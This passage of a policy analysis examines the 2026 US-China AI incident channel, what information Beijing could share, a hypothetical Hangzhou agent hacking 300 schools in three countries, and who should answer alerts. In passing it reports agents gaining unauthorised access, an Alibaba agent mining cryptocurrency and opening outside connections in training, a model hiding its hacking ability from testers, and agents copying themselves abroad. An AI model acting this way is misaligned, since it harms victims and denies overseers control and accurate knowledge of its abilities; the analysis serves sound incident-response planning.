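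Levite and colleagues propose that a government with a complaint should first raise it privately. The other government would investigate, report back and describe what it had done to prevent a repetition. If the other government showed no good faith within an agreed time, the first could go public. They also suggest starting with ransomware, which harms both countries and causes relatively little friction between them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the incident line that US officials announced before the September 2026 summit. Accidents with commercial AI agents might be a similar starting point for that line, because neither government would have to admit to hacking the other.

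## What Beijing could offer in an international exchange

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither government listed in its announcement what it would send. China could easily supply some things, such as its severity scales and test methods. It would struggle to supply the information another government would most want, because Chinese officials often don't have it themselves.

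### Two texts of one agreement

Economic officials negotiated the channel. They discussed it in New York on 20 September, the Sunday before the summit, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also placed the AI talks within the two countries' trade consultations. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported that Bessent afterwards spoke of an emergency hotline and named runaway AI agents as one of the main risks on which the two sides should reach a common view.

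Beijing took longer to confirm the hotline. When a reporter asked about it on 24 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun neither confirmed nor denied it and suggested asking the "competent department", without naming one, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？外交部回应* (2026).

Both governments had published their versions by 26 September. The table compares the wording of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with the State Council's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

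| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's text keeps the ordinary term. The difference is harmless unless an American official later reads "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced models. That reading would exclude incidents caused by fairly simple agents, which can also break into a hospital's computer systems.

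The missing definition of an incident is a bigger problem. Xinhua's Chinese text of the agreement uses the word *shijian* (事件), which also appears in the Chinese title of the Incident Reporting Measures. An official in Beijing who looked to the Measures for a definition would conclude that an incident requires harm to a network, its data or its applications. That definition would exclude a model that deceives its testers. Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses the looser phrase "AI-related incidents", which could include an ordinary data leak at an AI company.

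The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear which incidents each line would cover. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) recounts a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. That spring, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation called off.

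Wang suggests that this episode led to the AI channel. The dates fit, but neither government has linked the two, and Chinese experts had been calling for early warning on AI long before. The case is more useful as a test of which channel officials would use. An American model made the mistake, American soldiers nearly acted on it, and the ship was Chinese, so officials on either side could reasonably have used the AI channel, the military one or neither.

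### What officials left open

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz (2026) had already written in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger one.

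Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which would be a natural place for the details of the incident channel. The readout does not mention the channel or the session of the AI dialogue that was due that month. Leaders' readouts seldom cover details such as duty rosters, so this is weak evidence about what officials settled among themselves.

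A worsening dispute over chips could disrupt the channel. Wang notes that the US trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda in September. That probably made agreement easier, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips and a trade truce that lasts only until 10 January 2027. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the US Treasury, which leads on the AI channel, helped draft the latest restrictions, and that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures if they are not resolved.

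### What China could supply

Filing data would be the easiest operational information to share. Anyone can already search the CAC's register of algorithms and generative AI services. On request, Beijing could add the name of the person responsible for a service and a list of the registered apps that use its model. A foreign regulator that found a problem with a Chinese chatbot could then reach the right company in an hour. However, services that Chinese companies offer only abroad need no generative AI filing, so the CAC may have the least information about some of the products that foreigners use most.

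Beijing could base incident alerts on the first reports that network operators send to the authorities. Reports of major incidents at most companies should reach the national CAC within five hours. The CAC could remove the victim's name and share what kind of system failed, how it failed, and what stopped the damage. But the reporting form has no field for AI, so officials might send a warning about a strange intrusion without realising that an AI agent had carried it out.

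The closing report would be more useful to an engineer, because a company is most likely to explain a faulty agent there. But it also assigns blame and may contain trade secrets, so the CAC would have to write a summary rather than forward the original. The CAC could also give these summaries to Chinese companies, which do not receive them under the current rules.

MIIT could supply notices of flaws in AI products. A notice is most valuable and most dangerous before a fix exists. It would be safer for MIIT to tell the product's maker first and then publish the warning on the same day as its foreign counterparts. Foreign developers would want an assurance that Chinese intelligence agencies could not use the details before then, but Beijing has no convincing way to give one.

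China's severity scales are already public, and Beijing could offer an official English edition with worked examples. A foreign duty officer would then know that a "relatively large" leak involves at least a million people. The scales measure people affected, money lost and hours offline, so an incident in which an AI agent escaped from its test environment but did no damage would not receive a grade.

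Beijing could offer test methods, which fit the agenda Bessent described. The standard behind the generative AI filing is public, and the Shanghai AI laboratory has published its indicators for severe risks. A foreign institute could run the same tests on its own models without having to trust any Chinese result. Both countries would have reason to keep some test questions private, because a developer could train a model to pass them and because questions about biological weapons are sensitive.

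Laboratory findings would give the earliest warning. Chinese companies do not have to send them to the state, so Beijing would first need to collect them. Until it does, it could offer a partial substitute by asking state-backed laboratories to test the open models that Chinese companies have released and to share the results, including the models' names.

| Information | Does the state hold it? | Does it identify AI as a cause? | Could Beijing release it? | What another government would gain |
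|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing data | Yes, the CAC | It identifies AI services, not failures | Partly public; contacts on request | The right company to call |
| Incident alerts | Yes, for larger cybersecurity incidents | Only if the company mentions it | Yes, without names | Warning within hours |
| Closing reports | Yes, the CAC and its local offices | Often, in the company's own words | As summaries | The cause and a tested repair |
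| Vulnerability notices | Yes, MIIT | They identify the product; behavioural faults fit poorly | Yes, ideally once a fix exists | Time to protect its own systems |
| Severity scales | Yes, published | No | Already public | A way to interpret Chinese reports |
| Test methods | Yes, mostly published | They look for dangerous behaviour before it causes harm | Yes, apart from some questions | Results it can reproduce |
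| Laboratory findings | Mostly no | Yes | Only after the state or a company obtains consent or publishes them | Warning before a similar model causes harm |

Beijing could release the scales and methods immediately, but they would help only modestly. The closing reports and laboratory findings would help a great deal, but Beijing would need editors, new reporting duties or both to share them.

### An agent that attacks schools in three countries

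*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. The next cross-border incident involving an agent could start in China.

The Hangzhou company behind the homework chatbot uses an internal agent to collect old exam papers. At 02:00 on Saturday 12 December, the agent reaches a login page. It finds an unfixed flaw in an American school-records program, and over the next few hours it breaks into the systems of 300 schools in the United States, France and Canada, locking out the staff at some of them.

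| Time in Beijing | Step | Where the information could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent breaks into the first school | Nobody at the company is watching |
| 09:00 | Staff notice and stop the agent | They treat it as a software fault, or decide they have no duty to report |
| 13:00 | Latest time to tell Zhejiang's cyberspace office, if the Incident Reporting Measures apply | The form has no field for an AI agent |
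| 14:00 | Latest time for Zhejiang to tell the national CAC, if the incident is major | A "relatively large" incident has no such deadline |
| Not specified | Beijing decides whether to warn other governments | Officials wait for permission from above |
| Not specified | An American official receives the warning | It is after 01:00 in Washington, and the contact may not be on duty |

The information is most likely to stop at the company. China wrote the Measures to protect its own networks, and their thresholds refer to Chinese prefectures, Chinese critical infrastructure and the number of people affected. Locked computers in Ohio may not count towards any of them. Article 14 of the generative AI measures does not apply, because the agent is an internal tool. The company should tell the police if it suspects a crime, but its engineers may not think of their own program's mistake as one. A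 Chinese company whose agent attacks three countries could therefore have no clear duty to tell the CAC.

If the company reports anyway, the provincial office has to recognise what it has received. "Unauthorised access to external websites by an automated tool" would be accurate but sound routine. The office would probably react differently if the company wrote that an AI agent had found a new flaw by itself and used it 300 times.

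The CAC then needs approval to send a warning abroad. The legal limits on disclosure mostly apply to companies, and the state can authorise it, but neither government has published a rule on who decides or how quickly. A warning held over a weekend for a superior's signature would be nearly worthless.

News may well reach Beijing from abroad first. An American response team that traced the attacks to a server in Hangzhou could write to CNCERT, China's national response team, hours before the company's staff woke up. In that case the channel's most useful function would be to carry China's answer. One page would be enough if it contained:

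- the network addresses the agent used, so that schools could check their records;
- the name of the vulnerable program and a temporary way to protect it;
- whether the company has stopped the agent, and whether it left copies running elsewhere;
- the model the agent runs on;
- the telephone number of someone who can answer questions that night.

None of this would reveal pupils' names, the company's code or the design of the model. Chinese law also allows the company to tell the American maker directly about the flaw, which is the most urgent item. The maker could then warn its customers in all three countries before diplomats could pass on the information.

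### When one government should call the other

Wang identifies a dispute over who decides that an event is a "serious national security threat", and whether one country may set the threshold for both. China wants a reciprocal definition for practical as well as diplomatic reasons. Without one, Washington could expect a call about every Chinese model it distrusts and make no calls about American models.

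The threshold also has to be high enough to keep the line usable. Wang cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. A duty officer who received that many alerts would soon stop treating them as emergencies.

The Chinese severity grades alone would be a poor basis for deciding when to alert another government. A leak of a million people's records in one Chinese city is serious, but a foreign government can do nothing about it. A small intrusion by an agent that is copying itself to servers abroad might fall below every numerical threshold in the annex and still justify a call. California's list of triggers comes closer because it includes some kinds of deception, as well as loss of control that causes injury. But it was written for developers reporting to a state office, and danger to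 other countries is not one of its criteria.

Four questions would sort the cases better:

1. Has the harm crossed a border, or is it likely to?
2. Has the operator failed to contain the system, or is it unable to tell?
3. Could the other government still prevent harm if it knew?
4. Could the same fault appear in systems that the other country uses?

A yes to the third question and to at least one of the first two would justify an immediate call. The agent in the schools meets this test at both 02:00 and 09:00, because the flaw remains open after the agent has stopped. The agent that deletes a Chinese shop's database does not justify a call. If foreign companies use the same agent, a written notice within a few days would be enough.

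Incidents inside laboratories are harder to judge. ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, opened a connection to an outside computer. There was an argument for calling while its developers did not know where the traffic came from or whether it had spread. Once they had contained it, the episode was better suited to a technical meeting. The Beijing laboratory's model that hides its hacking ability from testers has not escaped or crossed a border, so it would not justify an urgent call. But the fourth question still applies, because an American developer may have a model that does the same.

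The channel and the dialogue that the governments agreed to set up could divide this work. Incident alerts and urgent flaw notices belong on the channel. Closing reports, test methods and laboratory findings belong in the dialogue, where specialists have time to question them. Filing data and severity scales help with both, and the two sides should exchange them before the first emergency.

Bessent's phrase about each side warning of incidents involving "its models" leaves unclear which side should give the warning. The Hangzhou company's agent might run on an American model, or on a Chinese open model that someone in Brazil has modified. Usually, the government that can stop the system is that of the country where the operator or server is located, so location would be a better basis for the duty to warn. The developer's government could help explain what happened.

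China may have an advantage in speed, because its deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are much shorter than California's for AI developers. If China extended these deadlines to incidents in which AI agents cause harm abroad, it could often send the first warning.

### Who would answer the call in Beijing

Wang found that no Chinese body had publicly taken responsibility for the hotline by late September. There are several candidates.

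- **The CAC** holds the filings and the cybersecurity incident reports, and it can call on other ministries. It is the natural owner of the channel. It is also China's main internet censor, so a foreign official might wonder whether its alert about a "harmful" chatbot concerned safety or politics.
- **CNCERT** has engineers who already exchange warnings with foreign response teams. It would need the CAC or the police to order a company to act, and it has published accusations of hacking against the United States.
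- **The Ministry of Public Security** can send officers to a company and stop a server. It was the main Chinese contact for the 2015 cybercrime hotline, but the United States has since charged two of its officers with hacking offences.
- **MIIT** knows about flaws in products and has testers at its research institute, CAICT. It does not receive most incident reports, and foreign companies distrust its handling of unfixed flaws.
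- **The Foreign Ministry** can speak for the government and has an embassy in Washington. It holds none of the technical information, and it has already referred questions about the hotline elsewhere.
- **He Lifeng's economic team** negotiated the agreement and matches the US Treasury in rank. It could get a quick decision from the leadership, but a trade dispute could also end its contacts with Washington.

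CnAISDA could help interpret a technical message but has no authority to act on one.

The best arrangement would probably make CNCERT the point of contact, with the CAC responsible for the exchange. CNCERT's parent centre has belonged to the CAC since 2018, so they would not need to negotiate a new relationship between ministries. CNCERT could share network addresses and warnings about flaws under standing permission, while the CAC would decide on anything that named a company or a model. He's office or the Foreign Ministry could handle the political consequences afterward.

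This would also separate urgent warnings from trade talks. The 2015 hotline fell out of use when the high-level meetings around it stopped, while CNCERT's routine exchanges continued. Washington faces the same choice, since the Treasury may be the right department to negotiate with a vice-premier, but a technical agency would be better placed to read a list of network addresses sent overnight.

### Objections to an exchange

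Beijing might use the channel to complain about foreign products and keep quiet about Chinese ones. MIIT issued a public warning about an American programming agent in July 2026, whereas the world learned about ROME from its own researchers. Each government has also suspected the other side of using AI safety for its own advantage. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media called an American executive's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

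A warning can be true and useful even if China is selective about which ones it sends. A school that fixes a flaw China reports is safer, whatever China's motive for reporting it. If countries agreed on which incidents require a warning, they could also notice when some warnings were missing. For example, if an AI agent in Hangzhou attacked schools abroad and Beijing sent no warning, the victims would know that China had either missed the attack or chosen not to report it. But this works only for harm that someone outside China can see. If a Chinese laboratory concealed a dangerous test result, other countries couldn't tell that there was anything to report.

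Some reports are much easier for the recipient to check than others. An engineer can test whether a flaw exists, search a server's logs for a network address, or repeat an experiment on an open model. Outsiders cannot easily confirm what a company says about the cause of an accident in its data centre or the behaviour of a model it has not released. This is a good reason to start with flaws, addresses and tests. If those prove reliable, officials would have some basis for judging reports they cannot check. The difficulty of checking some reports does little to justify having no exchange, since neither side has to act on a claim it does not believe.

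American critics can also point out that the exchange would be unequal. Chinese developers publish few safety results, and their government discloses almost nothing about the incident reports it receives. American companies publish more, so China can learn about many American failures without sharing anything in return. Chinese officials make the opposite complaint about American evidence of cyberattacks.

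The imbalance in what the governments themselves hold may be smaller, or even reversed. China has a national requirement to report cybersecurity incidents. In the United States, the closest equivalent specific to advanced AI is California's requirement, and those reports go to a state emergency office, not to the Treasury. Washington may have to set up a domestic channel for reporting AI incidents before it can meet its own commitments in an exchange.

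Reciprocity could still protect both sides if they followed the same rules for exchanging alerts. Each alert could have the same few fields and the same deadline for a reply, and each government could publish once a year how many alerts it had sent and received. Neither government published these counts for the 2015 hotline. Requiring each side to send the same number of alerts would be a mistake, because the country with fewer accidents would have nothing to trade.

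### Countries outside the channel

The September agreement covers two countries and does not include France or Canada, two of the three countries in the school case. They could learn of the attack from Washington, through their response teams' contacts with CNCERT, or from the software's maker.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to share alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither China nor the United States signed, so China's absence is weak evidence that it opposes sharing alerts, especially since it had agreed to share them with Washington six weeks earlier.

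Beijing says it prefers larger forums. On 28 September, a reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun that the new channel followed the narrower American approach of alerts between particular countries. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

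If an incident hit a school in Lyon on a Saturday morning, UN talks would not help, but CNCERT could by sending its foreign counterparts the same one-page warning that the CAC sends to Washington. Once the maker of the affected product had a fix, China could also publish the warning in English, which would reach countries that have no agreement with it.
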